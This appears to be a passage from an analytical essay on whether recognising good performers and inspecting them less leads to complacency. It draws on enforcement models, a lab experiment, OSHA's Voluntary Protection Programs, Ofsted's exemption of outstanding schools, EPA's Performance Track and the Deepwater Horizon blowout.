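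The result depends on the assumption that the status is worth nothing beyond lower fines. But facing enforcement is costly, as Gray and Shadbegian (2005) point out, and a firm that loses its status may also lose customers. In the example, these extra costs would have to reach about 533 for each period in the bad group, more than two and a half times the cost of compliance, before it paid the firm to comply in the good group. If inspectors visited the good group as often as the bad one, about 196 would be enough. A valuable status is therefore a weak incentive to comply if inspectors are unlikely to notice a lapse.

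Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*, objects that Harrington's results rely heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. In practice, the good group probably contains several kinds of firm, and the regulator can't easily tell them apart.

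Suppose a regulator oversees 100 plants under the rules above. Compliance costs 5 at 60 of them, 200 at 30 and 400 at the remaining 10. The 60 low-cost plants always comply and eventually stay in the good group, while the 10 high-cost plants never comply and eventually stay in the bad group. The other 30 move back and forth, with about 21 in the good group at any time. The good group then has about 81 plants, 26 percent of which are violating, and the bad group has about 19, of which 52 percent are violating.

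The status is informative here, because a plant in the good group is about half as likely to be violating as one in the bad group. But about two-thirds of all violations are in the good group, where inspectors seldom go. In an average period, inspectors would catch about four violators in the good group and five in the bad group, so their records would make the bad group look like the bigger problem.

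### The model in the laboratory

The model is hard to test on real firms because researchers rarely know what a firm does when no inspector is there, although some have studied firms that move between such groups. In a laboratory, the experimenter sees every choice. Cason and Gangadharan recruited 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, each of whom made 61 decisions to comply or violate. The students knew the fines and the odds, and earned between $6.75 and $15.25 depending on how they did.

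Students made the decisions in seven sequences with different compliance costs and return chances. Each sequence had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every period, which gives future periods the same weight as a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how often students complied, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Compliance cost | Chance of return | Complied in the good group | Complied in the bad group |
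|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 83% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| 100 | 0.9 | 17% (0%) | 82% (100%) |
| 200 | 0.9 | 11% (0%) | 63% (100%) |
| 375 | 0.9 | 7% (0%) | 36% (0%) |
| 100 | 0.1 | 27% (0%) | 78% (100%) |
| 200 | 0.1 | 14% (0%) | 51% (0%) |
| 375 | 0.1 | 10% (0%) | 19% (0%) |

The third row is the worked example. Students complied 11 percent of the time in the good group and 63 percent in the bad, so most of them relaxed when inspections were rare and fines were low. Cason and Gangadharan note that an earlier experiment, by Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, found similar compliance rates of 12 and 75 percent in its closest treatment. Clark and colleagues called the choices "Option A" and "Option B" instead of "comply" and "violate", and the similar results suggest that the moral overtones of the words made little difference.

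Enforcement leverage also raised compliance, but much less sharply than the model predicts. At a compliance cost of 200, cutting the chance of returning to the good group from 0.9 to 0.1 should have reduced compliance in the bad group from 100 percent to zero, but it fell only from 63 to 51 percent. Leverage also had some effect where the model predicts none. At a cost of 375, compliance never pays in either group, yet students in the bad group complied 36 percent of the time when returning was easy and 19 percent when it was hard.

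Cason and Gangadharan explain the difference from theory by mistakes. The model's firms always choose the cheapest strategy, however small the saving, whereas people tend to choose it more reliably when a mistake would cost them more. The researchers therefore made the probability of choosing a strategy depend on its cost. If C is the expected cost of a strategy, its probability is

e^(−C/μ) / (the sum of e^(−C/μ) over the three strategies)

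where μ measures how noisy people's choices are. When μ is close to zero, people nearly always pick the cheapest strategy, and when it is very large they choose almost at random. The estimate for the whole experiment was 976.

In the worked example, this formula gives compliance of 13 percent in the good group and 71 percent in the bad group, fairly close to the students' actual 11 and 63 percent. With a return chance of 0.1, it gives 58 percent in the bad group, compared with an actual 51 percent. Many students in that group still complied because the mistake cost them little. The mixed strategy cost 1,737, compared with 1,500 for never complying.

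The students also made fewer mistakes as they gained experience. The estimate of μ fell from 1,144 in the first four sequences to 747 in the last three. In those last three, compliance in the worked example was 4 percent in the good group and 71 percent in the bad. The researchers considered whether risk aversion could explain the extra compliance, but found no role for it in their estimates. A few unusually honest students did not account for it either, since every student violated at least a third of the time.

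In theory, the scheme that needs the fewest inspections makes compliance only just worthwhile for firms in the bad group. If firms make mistakes as the students did, they would comply only about half the time under such a scheme, so the regulator needs to make compliance worthwhile by a clear margin.

The experiment shows that people will readily take advantage of light inspection when they know the chance of being inspected. Nobody praised the students or told them they were safe, and a violation could not hurt anyone, so complacency does not explain their lapses. Managers of a chemical plant have stronger reasons to comply, including their own safety. They also have to guess the chance of an inspection, and skipping a valve test may require several people to go along.

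### When a reputation is worth protecting

The firms in Harrington's model care only about fines and the cost of compliance, but a recognised firm may also want to keep its good reputation with customers. In the model in *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013), a good reputation can make a firm work harder or let it relax, depending on whether the public learns about the firm mainly from good news or from bad news.

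In their model, a firm sells a product of high or low quality. Customers can't directly observe the quality or the firm's investment in it. The firm's reputation is the probability customers assign to the quality being high, and the higher it is, the more they pay. Quality stays the same until a random shock makes it obsolete, and the firm's investment at that time determines the new quality. A firm that stops investing can therefore keep benefiting from its past work for a while, much as well-maintained valves don't all fail in the week a plant stops maintaining them.

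Suppose customers learn about a firm's quality only from breakthroughs, which a low-quality firm never has. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn give the example of a successful trial in biotechnology. A breakthrough makes customers certain that quality is high, so an obscure firm gains a great deal from one, but a firm that customers already trust completely gains nothing. The firm therefore invests while its reputation is low and stops once its reputation passes a certain level. If no new breakthrough comes, customers gradually lose confidence until the firm has reason to invest again, and the cycle repeats.

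Now suppose customers learn about quality only from bad news, such as exploding batteries, and only low-quality firms have such breakdowns. A single breakdown then destroys a firm's reputation. The most trusted firm has the most to lose, so it keeps investing in quality, while a firm with a poor reputation has little to protect and stops investing.

Accidents are bad news, which seems to imply that a firm praised for safety will be especially careful. But this depends on how often carelessness leads to an accident. In the bad-news case, a firm with a perfect reputation keeps investing only if

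c < λμ(1 − c) / (r(r + λ + μ))

where c is the cost of investment as a share of the revenue that a perfect reputation brings, λ is the yearly rate of shocks to quality, μ is the yearly rate of breakdowns at a low-quality firm, and r is the interest rate. Take a plant whose equipment and habits turn over about every five years, so that λ is 0.2, and an interest rate of 10 percent. If carelessness leads to a breakdown about once a decade, the firm will spend up to a third of its revenue on preventing one. If it leads to a breakdown only once a century, the limit falls to about 6 percent.

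Reputation should therefore protect better against frequent failures than against rare disasters. But the calculation covers only lost revenue. An explosion also destroys equipment and may kill workers, which gives managers further reasons to prevent one.

The public may also find an accident hard to interpret, because careful firms have accidents too. Suppose an accident is five times as likely at a careless firm as at a careful one. If people think there is a 50 percent chance that a firm is careful, then by Bayes' theorem an accident should lower this to 17 percent. If they start at 99 percent, it should fall only to 95 percent. The most trusted firm would lose little trust, since people would attribute the accident to bad luck.

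With ambiguous signals like these, the firm with the best reputation may have reason to relax after all. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that firms with low and middling reputations invest while those with the best reputations do not, for a range of such signals and provided investment is cheap. In one numerical example, customers receive a steady flow of imprecise information, and the firm stops investing once customers are 90 percent sure that its quality is high.

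Which of these cases fits a recognised plant probably depends on what people can learn from an accident. A worker's sprained ankle is little evidence of how well managers run the site. An explosion that investigators trace to years of skipped valve tests is much harder for managers to excuse, so fear of such an investigation could keep them careful even at a highly trusted plant. This only works if the public expects a thorough investigation and hears the result.

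Awards and high ratings are good news, and the model suggests that they motivate firms seeking them more than firms that already hold them. A drilling contractor that has never won a safety prize can improve its reputation by winning one, but customers learn little when a contractor that wins every year wins again. The regular winner may still work to avoid the embarrassment of losing, in which case not winning acts as bad news.

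The models also differ on what a firm does after losing its good standing. Harrington's firm works hard in the bad group because a clean inspection will probably restore its status. In the bad-news reputation model, a disgraced firm gives up because customers assume it has stopped investing, and nothing it does can persuade them otherwise. The difference comes largely from the chance of recovery, since Harrington's firm also gives up when that chance is low enough. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn describe an intermediate case, in which news is bad but ambiguous and a firm tries harder after one failure but gives up after repeated failures.

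They cite a study of eBay sellers as consistent with the bad-news case. After a seller received negative feedback, the seller became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. Sellers may have stopped trying once their reputation had suffered. Alternatively, the first complaint may have tended to come when a seller was already running into trouble or had already decided to leave.

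## What happens when good performers are excused routine inspection?

Harrington's model predicts that many firms will relax once inspectors rarely visit them, and several regulators have created groups of good performers like the one in his model. OSHA has run its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982. England exempted its best-rated schools from routine inspection for eight years and then resumed inspecting them, which produced better data, although mostly about teaching. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a similar arrangement with factories and other facilities and abandoned it in 2009.

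### How VPP works

A worksite must apply to join OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. Under the *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), its three-year injury rates must be below its industry's average for at least one of the last three years. It must have no open OSHA investigation and no upheld wilful violation in the past five years, and no union on the site may oppose the application. The site also needs a safety management system that includes finding and controlling hazards and training staff.

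A team then visits the site to read injury logs and accident reports, walk through the site and interview employees the team chooses. GAO reported in 2009 that a first visit usually lasted about four days and involved three to five OSHA staff. The visit is not for enforcement. If the team finds a hazard, the site has up to 90 days to remove it, as long as the site protects workers in the meantime. OSHA's inspectors cannot use what the team learned unless the site refuses to correct a hazard, the team recommends enforcement and the head of OSHA agrees.

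Sites that meet every requirement get Star status, which has no time limit. Those with good systems that still need work can enter at a lower level, called Merit. Star sites made up more than 95 percent of the federal programme when GAO examined it. Sites at both levels come off the list for programmed inspections.

Each February, a Star site sends OSHA its injury figures and its own assessment of its safety system. Plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals also answer questions about process safety. OSHA returns every three to five years to decide whether the site should stay in the program. If nothing has gone seriously wrong since the last visit, its team can do a shorter review focused on what has changed.

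VPP therefore replaces the chance of a surprise inspection, with possible fines, with an arranged visit every few years from people who mainly want to see how the safety system works. That chance was probably small for many sites anyway, since the United States had about 8.6 million worksites in 2009. A Star site may well see government officials more often than an unrecognised factory does, so VPP is an imperfect test of what happens when inspections stop.

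### Sites that kept their status after a death

GAO identified 30 approved sites where 32 workers died between January 2003 and August 2008, and looked at what OSHA did afterwards. OSHA put five of the sites on a one-year conditional status, and another five withdrew. Seventeen stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, and OSHA had not yet finished investigating the remaining three.

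One of the sites that stayed in the programme had three fatal accidents in about five years. Another kept its Star status although inspectors found ten violations there connected with a death. Seven were serious, and one of the ten concerned discrepancies in the injury records. OSHA's regional offices had not recorded their decisions in the programme's files, so GAO had to reconstruct them from inspection records and interviews.

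GAO's findings suggest that the status was hard to lose, but they don't show that approved sites had become more dangerous. VPP covered more than 885,000 workers by the end of 2008, and GAO didn't compare the deaths with those at similar sites outside the scheme. In Harrington's model, an inspector who finds a violation always moves the firm to the bad group. But if a site can have seven serious violations linked to a death and remain a Star site, its managers have less reason to fear losing the status.

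High injury rates did not reliably lead to removal either. In 2007, 12 percent of approved sites had at least one three-year average injury rate above their industry's average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had been above average in each of the previous four years and was still a Star site. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to make such sites agree to a plan to reduce injuries, but the national office did not check whether the regional offices did so.

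The programme's growth may explain some of this. VPP more than doubled from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, while OSHA gave its regions yearly targets for new members. Several regional administrators told GAO that they would struggle to expand further with the staff they had. Rapid growth also makes complacency harder to detect, because if OSHA admitted weaker sites to meet its targets, average performance would fall even if no individual site became complacent.

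In a 2013 audit, the Labor Department's Inspector General concluded that OSHA's controls still could not ensure that only exemplary sites stayed in the program. About 13 percent of participants had above-average injury rates or citations for safety violations. An audit like this can identify sites that don't deserve their status, but it can't show whether they deteriorated after joining or were never very good.

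OSHA's current rules are stricter about deaths, and a site can no longer keep its VPP status simply by waiting for the next scheduled review. Within 30 days of a report that a site's employee has died, OSHA makes the site's status inactive and asks it to take down its VPP flag. If the death was work-related and leads to citations, officials must meet the site's managers, normally in person. The site then faces removal unless the regional office decides against it.

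### What the injury comparisons show

OSHA's main evidence for VPP is that approved sites have lower injury rates than their industries. OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2019 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,163 sites outside construction, with more than 376,000 workers. On average, their total injury rate was 51 percent below the industry figure, and their rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer was 55 percent below. OSHA estimates that these sites avoided 5,453 injuries that year.

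The word "avoided" implies that VPP, or at least the safety systems it requires, prevented the injuries. But sites need a below-average injury rate to join, so approved sites would probably have had lower injury rates than their industry averages even if the programme had no effect.

The earlier example of a thousand sites shows roughly how large this selection effect could be. The average site has 3 injuries a year, and true rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 6 and rate 2. Suppose the programme admits every site with a below-average injury rate over three years, meaning fewer than 9 injuries. A site with y injuries in those years has an expected true rate of (6 + y)/5. Even if the programme has no effect on safety, the admitted sites would be expected to average about 2.3 injuries a year, or 24 percent below the industry average.

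If the sites' true rates are twice as spread out (shape 1.5 and rate 0.5), the admitted sites average about 1.5 injuries a year, which is 49 percent below average and close to the gap OSHA reports. Nobody knows whether real sites vary this much, but selection alone could plausibly explain most of the gap, even without counting managers who apply because they already care about safety, or sites that leave when their rates rise.

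The entry rule also favors some small sites. OSHA lets a site use the best three of its last four years if two injuries in a year would be enough to push its rate to or above the industry average. Suppose a small site is exactly average, with one injury expected each year. If it can drop the worst of four such years, the remaining three will average about 0.65 injuries, so its reported rate will be about 35 percent below the industry average. Its rate would then seem to rise after admission, through regression to the mean, even if the site worked just as carefully as before.

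OSHA's figures give another reason for doubt. The 1,156 Star sites had injury rates 51 percent below their industries' averages, but the six Merit sites, whose safety systems were thought to need improvement, were 86 percent below. Six sites are far too few to show that Merit sites are safer, but the result fits the view that an injury rate can be a poor measure of a safety system's quality. The sites also report their own injury figures, in yearly self-evaluations.

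OSHA commissioned the Gallup Organization to study the effects of its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). Gallup sent a questionnaire to all 834 sites then in the federal programme and reported in 2005. Only 46 percent responded, and 34 percent, or about 280 sites, completed it. Sites with rising injury rates may have been less willing to respond. GAO found that Gallup had not verified the sites' figures or allowed for other influences on their injury rates. Two-thirds of the report dealt with mentoring and outreach instead of safety results. GAO concluded that the study could not be used to show whether VPP worked.

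OSHA officials told GAO that they had no plans for another evaluation because they considered members' low injury rates the best measure of success. There still seems to be no published study that follows approved sites and matched controls from before approval to years afterwards, so the evidence does not show whether sites become more or less safe after gaining Star status.

### Good paperwork and poor practice

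The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, examined VPP in 2011. Some critics told its reporters that they suspected "cosmetic compliance", in which a company prepares excellent documents but leaves the work unchanged. Wade Smith, a former safety official for large construction contractors, said that contractors in the programme were better than others at looking safe but were no safer.

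Accident files gave this some support. After an explosion at a Tropicana plant in Florida, OSHA found that the company had not fully implemented its programme for managing hazardous substances. After a tank lid blew off and killed a worker at the Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania, OSHA found that managers had known staff were not following a written procedure for work on pressurised tanks. Tobyhanna had been in VPP since the late 1990s, according to GAO.

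Complacency is one of several explanations that fit such cases. The procedure may have existed only on paper from the start, in which case the on-site review missed the problem. Or staff may have followed it during the application and stopped later, because they thought the site was safe or because nobody was likely to check. Investigators could tell these explanations apart only if accident files recorded what people did in earlier years.

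ConocoPhillips's refinery in Ponca City, Oklahoma, comes closer to a decline after recognition. In July 2003, seven months after it earned Merit status, a flash fire killed one worker and injured another. OSHA cited the refinery for a serious violation but soon reapproved it for VPP. The United Steelworkers eventually withdrew the union support that the programme's rules required, and the company left the programme in 2007.

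Jason Smith, a maintenance worker and union representative at the ConocoPhillips refinery, said that conditions had improved but that "once they got the flag" the old combative atmosphere returned. He thought the company wanted to fly the flag without doing much to deserve it. If he was right, the cause was incentives or insincerity rather than complacency, since managers can want the flag without believing the refinery is safe. ConocoPhillips did not respond to the reporters, and one employee's account can't establish what its managers thought.

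Employees who supported VPP told GAO that it had created a "mindset of safety" and that one site had fixed problems workers had been complaining about for years. Many union officials interviewed by the Center for Public Integrity also thought the programme could improve safety. Their main complaint was that OSHA wanted to expand it and didn't supervise it closely enough.

### The move towards fewer visits

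The US government has since decided to expand VPP. In July 2025 the Labor Department announced a wider "self-audit" initiative for employers. According to Safety+Health, an American trade magazine, the department said an expanded VPP would let businesses evaluate themselves regularly and "avoid routine inspections". The following month OSHA's acting head announced a new level of distinction for long-standing members (Laihow, 2025, *Remarks for Voluntary Protection Programs Participants' Association 2025 Safety+ Symposium*).

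OSHA introduced VPP Elite, a new level of its Voluntary Protection Programs, in June 2026. Star sites can qualify after 15 consecutive years in the programme if, for the last five, they have kept their injury rates below average and had no work-related deaths or serious citations. OSHA then visits them every seven to eight years instead of every three to five. Elite sites must answer extra questions, which may cover leading indicators, in their yearly self-evaluations. OSHA says the change will save staff time and make room for new members.

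The longer a site has been in the programme without trouble, the longer it can now go without a visit. This is reasonable if past performance predicts future performance well. But a plant can change a lot in eight years, and the five-year test mostly covers injuries and citations. Five years without a disaster is even weaker evidence of process safety than the ten clean years in the earlier example.

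OSHA also created VPP Emeritus, for sites with at least 25 consecutive years of Star status. These sites leave the programme with a letter of commendation and the right to buy a commemorative brass plate. They no longer receive on-site evaluations or submit self-evaluations, and OSHA puts them back on its lists for programmed inspections. Unlike Elite sites, which have more of both, Emeritus sites have recognition without good-performer status.

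If enough sites choose each option, researchers could compare overdue maintenance and accidents at Emeritus sites, which keep the honour but lose the exemption, with those at sites of similar age that stay in VPP. Self-selection could bias this comparison, because sites confident of passing a surprise inspection may be more likely to choose Emeritus. Comparing sites just short of 15 years in the programme with those just past it would reduce this problem, since the two groups should differ little apart from the longer gap between visits after 15 years.

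OSHA plans to evaluate Elite after five years. It gives only two reasons it might end the scheme: too few sites accept the distinction, or relatively few can qualify for it and keep it. The number of sites that lose Elite status after a death or citation would give some indication of safety. But a site that neglects its relief valves would count as a success unless an accident, a complaint or a scheduled visit exposed the neglect.

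Volunteers from other approved sites do much of the reviewing. Laihow said that more than 70 percent of VPP on-site evaluations include at least one of these OSHA-trained volunteers, and that there were 1,161 of them in 2025. A volunteer from another chemical plant may notice things that a government official would miss. But she works for a company that benefits from the programme's reputation, which might make her slower to recommend that a member lose its status.

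Some members of Congress want to give VPP a permanent legal basis. In March 2026, a House committee sent the full House a bill to do this, the U.S. Congress' *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have allowed up to 5 percent of OSHA's yearly budget to go to VPP, according to Safety+Health's *Amid push to deregulate OSHA and cut budgets, lawmakers debate compliance assistance*. Representative Ilhan Omar objected at a hearing that programmes to help employers comply were "no substitute for clear standards that are actively enforced".

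### England's outstanding schools

In England, the Department for Education exempted primary and secondary schools rated outstanding from routine inspection in 2012. It wanted to reduce the burden of inspection and give successful schools more freedom. The exemption ended in November 2020. Ofsted then began inspecting every school that had been exempt, which OSHA has never done with its Star sites.

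Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that when the exemption ended, 43 percent of the 3,400 exempt schools had not had a graded inspection for at least ten years. Another 38 percent had gone between five and ten years without one. Ofsted could still visit an exempt school if the school changed significantly or if it had concerns, for instance after complaints or a fall in exam results. In 2018/19 it inspected 11 percent of exempt schools.

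Ofsted gave 371 of these schools a graded inspection in 2021/22, and only 17 percent kept the outstanding grade. Another 62 percent fell one grade to good, which does not necessarily mean they had become bad schools. The remaining 21 percent fell at least two grades, to requires improvement or inadequate.

Regression to the mean would have lowered some grades whatever the schools did, but it shouldn't leave formerly outstanding schools worse than ordinary ones. The table compares the formerly outstanding schools with all schools at their most recent inspection.

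| | Schools | Outstanding | Good | Requires improvement | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly exempt primary | 266 | 14% | 65% | 18% | 3% |
| All primary | 16,644 | 15% | 74% | 8% | 2% |
| Formerly exempt secondary | 105 | 25% | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| All secondary | 3,325 | 18% | 62% | 14% | 6% |

The secondary schools did about as well as secondary schools in general, or slightly better. The primary schools did worse. About 21 percent of them fell into the two lowest grades, compared with 10 percent of all primary schools, a difference that chance alone can't easily explain.

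However, old grades made the national figures look better. Roughly 2,500 formerly exempt primary schools had not yet had a graded inspection, and they made up most of the 15 percent of primary schools listed as outstanding. Without them, about 12 percent of primary schools were in the two lowest grades. The formerly exempt schools that had been inspected still did considerably worse.

Ofsted warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison. It first inspected the schools that had waited longest, so those it saw in 2021/22 may not be typical of all exempt schools. Their previous inspections had been more than 13 years earlier on average, around 2008, so some could have declined before the exemption began. Many had since changed headteacher, and the lower grade may reflect decisions a previous head made years earlier.

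The standard had also changed. Ofsted introduced new inspection frameworks in 2015 and 2019, the second with more emphasis on the curriculum, and 82 percent of the exempt schools had not been inspected under either. About a fifth had earned their last grade in a lighter inspection that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. A school could therefore lose its grade even if its teaching had not changed since 2008.

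A second set of inspections suggests that the long gap is not the whole explanation. Schools graded outstanding since September 2015 usually got a shorter visit, in which inspectors could raise concerns about the grade but not change it. Ofsted made 130 of these visits in 2021/22 and found that 59 percent of the schools might no longer be outstanding, though inspectors need less evidence to raise a concern than to lower a grade. These schools had been inspected under more recent frameworks and had gone at most about seven years without a graded inspection.

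Retention had improved by 2023/24, when about 40 percent of the formerly exempt schools that had a graded inspection kept their outstanding grade. The first year's results may have been especially bad because Ofsted started with the schools that had gone longest without inspection. But schools inspected later also had more time to prepare for the new framework and knew that inspectors were coming.

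To estimate the effect of the exemption itself, a researcher would need to know how often outstanding schools kept the grade at routine inspections before 2012. If an outstanding school had the same chance of losing the grade every year, that chance would have to be about 12.7 percent for only 17 percent to still be outstanding after 13 years (0.873^13 ≈ 0.17). As a benchmark, 58 percent would still be outstanding after four years at that rate (0.873^4 ≈ 0.58).

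If routine inspections every four years had confirmed the grade at about 58 percent of outstanding schools, the exemption would seem not to have affected how quickly schools declined. If they had confirmed it at 80 percent, schools would have declined about twice as fast without inspection. The new frameworks could explain part of that difference, so the best comparison would be with schools inspected under the same rules.

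### Could Ofsted tell which schools were slipping?

Ofsted used exam results, staffing data and complaints to decide which exempt schools to visit, much as a safety regulator might rely on reported injuries in place of routine visits. During the exemption it carried out 2,900 inspections of outstanding schools, and 71 percent of them ended with a lower grade. Ofsted says this high proportion shows that routine inspection is important.

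That conclusion doesn't follow from the 71 percent alone. Ofsted generally chose these schools because it was worried about them, so it should have expected to find many problems. If it chose well, the schools it left alone should have been in better condition.

There is little sign that Ofsted's data had separated the schools that were slipping from those that weren't. The schools that had a graded inspection in 2021/22 had passed many risk assessments without causing enough concern for a visit, yet 83 percent of them lost their outstanding grade. The newer framework and the longer gap between inspections could account for some of this. Still, the data's apparent failure to identify declining schools is better evidence for routine inspection than the 71 percent, and it should worry any regulator that plans to monitor good performers mainly through the figures they report.

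Trusts that run several schools may have done some of the checking that inspectors had stopped doing. By the end of the exemption, 45 percent of the exempt schools were academies or free schools, which are state-funded but independent of the local authority, and most of these belonged to such trusts. Among the primary schools inspected in 2021/22, 24 percent of academies kept the outstanding grade, compared with 9 percent of schools under local authorities. But schools that became academies may also have differed in ways unrelated to oversight.

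None of this is direct evidence of complacency. Ofsted did not ask heads how good they thought their schools were before and after the exemption, and the grades alone can't separate complacency from an incentive effect or from the loss of an inspector's advice.

The evidence from schools is also more about educational quality than safety. The closest measure of safety is safeguarding, the arrangements that protect pupils from abuse and other harm. Inspectors judged it effective in 97 percent of the 371 schools, all but about 11. This is reassuring, since schools could lose their outstanding grade for teaching and still protect their pupils adequately. But inspectors can only judge safeguarding effective or ineffective, so a school could become noticeably less careful and still pass. Teaching and safeguarding may also respond differently to a lack of inspection, and a chemical plant's maintenance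 may respond differently from both.

### The end of Performance Track

EPA launched Performance Track in 2000. To join, a facility needed a good record of complying with environmental law and a formal system for managing its environmental effects, and it had to promise specific improvements beyond what the law required, such as using less water. In return, EPA publicised its membership, relaxed some reporting rules and gave it low priority for routine inspection. More than 500 facilities eventually belonged.

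EPA's Inspector General reviewed the programme in 2007. Most of the members in its samples did better than their industries on compliance and toxic releases, but some did worse. Of 30 members whose promises it checked, only two had kept all of them. The others may still have improved, since a factory that promised to cut its water use by 10 percent and managed 8 would have broken its promise. Missed promises are also a poor measure of complacency, because an ambitious member could miss more of them than a lazy one.

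Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who studied Performance Track for years, doubted that it had identified the best performers. In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), they found no sound basis for EPA's claims that members achieved exceptional results. Members stood out more clearly for being willing to engage with regulators and community groups. If recognition went to facilities that were good at dealing with outsiders, a later poor result would not necessarily mean that their standards had fallen.

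Lisa Jackson, the new head of EPA, closed the programme in the spring of 2009, a few months after the Philadelphia Inquirer published a highly critical investigation of it. Hundreds of facilities lost their low inspection priority at the same time, for reasons that had little to do with their own conduct, which makes the closure a better natural experiment than most. A researcher could compare violations at former members with those at matched facilities that never joined, before and after 2009. If members had relaxed because inspectors seldom came, inspections soon after the closure should find more violations at former members than at the matched facilities, and the gap should narrow as the former members got used to regular visits.

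## What do accidents at award-winning operators show?

People who think safety awards cause complacency often point to disasters that came soon after the praise. In *Safety Awards for Big Polluters*, Graham gives two examples from 2010. The offshore regulator had named BP a finalist for a safety award when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. Massey Energy, a coal company, received three federal safety awards the year before an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners.

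Praise may have made these companies less vigilant, or the awards may have been based on the wrong measure, so that the companies were never as safe as the awards suggested. The timing of the faults can help distinguish between these explanations. If praise reduced vigilance, checks and maintenance should have been better before the award than after it. If the measure was wrong, the faults probably either predate the award or are of a kind its judges never examined.

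### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rushed up from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean, killing eleven workers. Executives from both companies were on board. A senior BP official who had left the rig four days earlier testified that visitors were coming to commend the crew for seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010).

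Both companies had also won praise from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling and gave yearly safety awards at district and national level. Press accounts of these awards are not always reliable. Fox News' *Interior Department Postpones Safety Awards Luncheon That Included BP* (2010) called Transocean the "big winner" of the previous year's award. But the Minerals Management Service's *MMS Presents SAFE and OLA Awards* (2009) names Noble Drilling as the winning drilling contractor and Devon Energy as the winner among large operators. The agency's announcements and lists of finalists give this record:

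| Award | BP | Transocean |
|---|---|---|
| District, for 2008 | Won in two of five districts, for production | Won in one district, for drilling |
| National, presented in May 2009 | Finalist | Finalist on one list, absent from another |
| District, for 2009 | None | None |
| National, due in May 2010 | Finalist | Not a finalist |

Rigzone's *MMS Names SAFE Program Winners in Gulf of Mexico Region* reprints the district results for 2008. The Minerals Management Service's *MMS Recognizes Companies for Safety Excellence* (2010), published five days before the blowout, gives the results for 2009. Danenberger's *MMS names National SAFE finalists; winners to be announced during OTC event* (2009) lists Transocean, but Offshore's *MMS announces Safety Awards for Excellence (SAFE) finalists* (2009) does not. The 2010 list of finalists comes from a copy of the agency's web page on Daily Kos (2010),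 a political blog. The MMS cancelled that year's ceremony after the disaster, so BP never won the award.

Sources also disagree about what the awards measured. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) counts 15 safety awards to Transocean and BP over the years. The Board found that the award criteria focused on worker injuries and did not show how well a company controlled major hazards. Danenberger, who then ran the MMS's offshore regulatory programmes, wrote that the agency based the awards on compliance and incident data and the views of its field offices. Companies could not nominate themselves.

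His later recollections, in Bud's Offshore Energy's *US Offshore Program* (2022), suggest another way the award could mislead. He recalls that inspectors checked thousands of components on BP's production platforms in 2008 and found no violations. BP's drilling record was weaker and concerned inspectors, so the MMS gave the 2009 national award to Devon instead. He had retired before the agency considered the 2010 awards, but understood that BP was the leading candidate. If so, a few weeks after its drilling disaster, BP nearly won the regulator's highest honour largely for how it ran its platforms.

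The drilling operation had serious weaknesses by then. On the day of the blowout, the crew was preparing to leave the well sealed until BP was ready to produce oil from it. They first had to lower the pressure in the well and check whether anything flowed in, which would mean the cement seal had failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no written procedure for this test and no written criteria for passing it. The plan for sealing the well had changed five times in a week, apparently without a formal hazard assessment. In March, the crew had been slow to respond when oil and gas entered the well, and Transocean seems to have changed nothing as a result.

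Some of the neglect was much older. In 2004, Transocean assessed the rig's major accident hazards and made 27 recommendations. Almost all concerned personal safety, and none dealt with blowouts. The crew's seven years without a lost-time accident had begun only about a year before the assessment, so a long clean record can hardly explain the omission.

The companies' own figures would not have exposed these weaknesses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examined a performance report that BP compiled for its Gulf of Mexico managers in 2009. BP's report had entries for overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks, but no numbers for either. Transocean based the safety part of its senior managers' bonuses on injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. Safety counted for 20 percent of a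 bonus and financial results for 70 percent.

Transocean also required everyone on the rig to hand in a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen. Some workers told investigators that they hesitated to report colleagues because people had lost their jobs over such cards. Workers also said that safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content. A misunderstood pressure test is harder to report on a card than a missing pair of safety glasses.

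Investigators at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that low injury rates can create a false sense of security about process safety. Months after the blowout, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, still told employees that the company's safety record had been improving, citing injury rates and deaths at work. He called the accident "a terrible exception to that trend".

However, the crew's behaviour that evening doesn't look like complacency. They spent 80 minutes discussing the pressure test, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The pressure in the drill pipe was 1,400 pounds per square inch, which should have warned them that the seal was leaking, but a second line into the well produced no flow for 30 minutes. An experienced supervisor said such readings happened "all the time", and others questioned his explanation before accepting it. At about 9.31 p.m. the crew noticed another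 odd reading, stopped the pumps and looked for a faulty valve or pipe at the surface. Oil and gas reached the rig floor within nine minutes.

The Board describes the crew in those last minutes as "neither idle nor complacent". It attributes their mistaken belief that the well was sealed to the apparent success of the test, not to the rig's safety record. Better training in how to challenge a colleague's explanation might have helped them more than a warning against pride.

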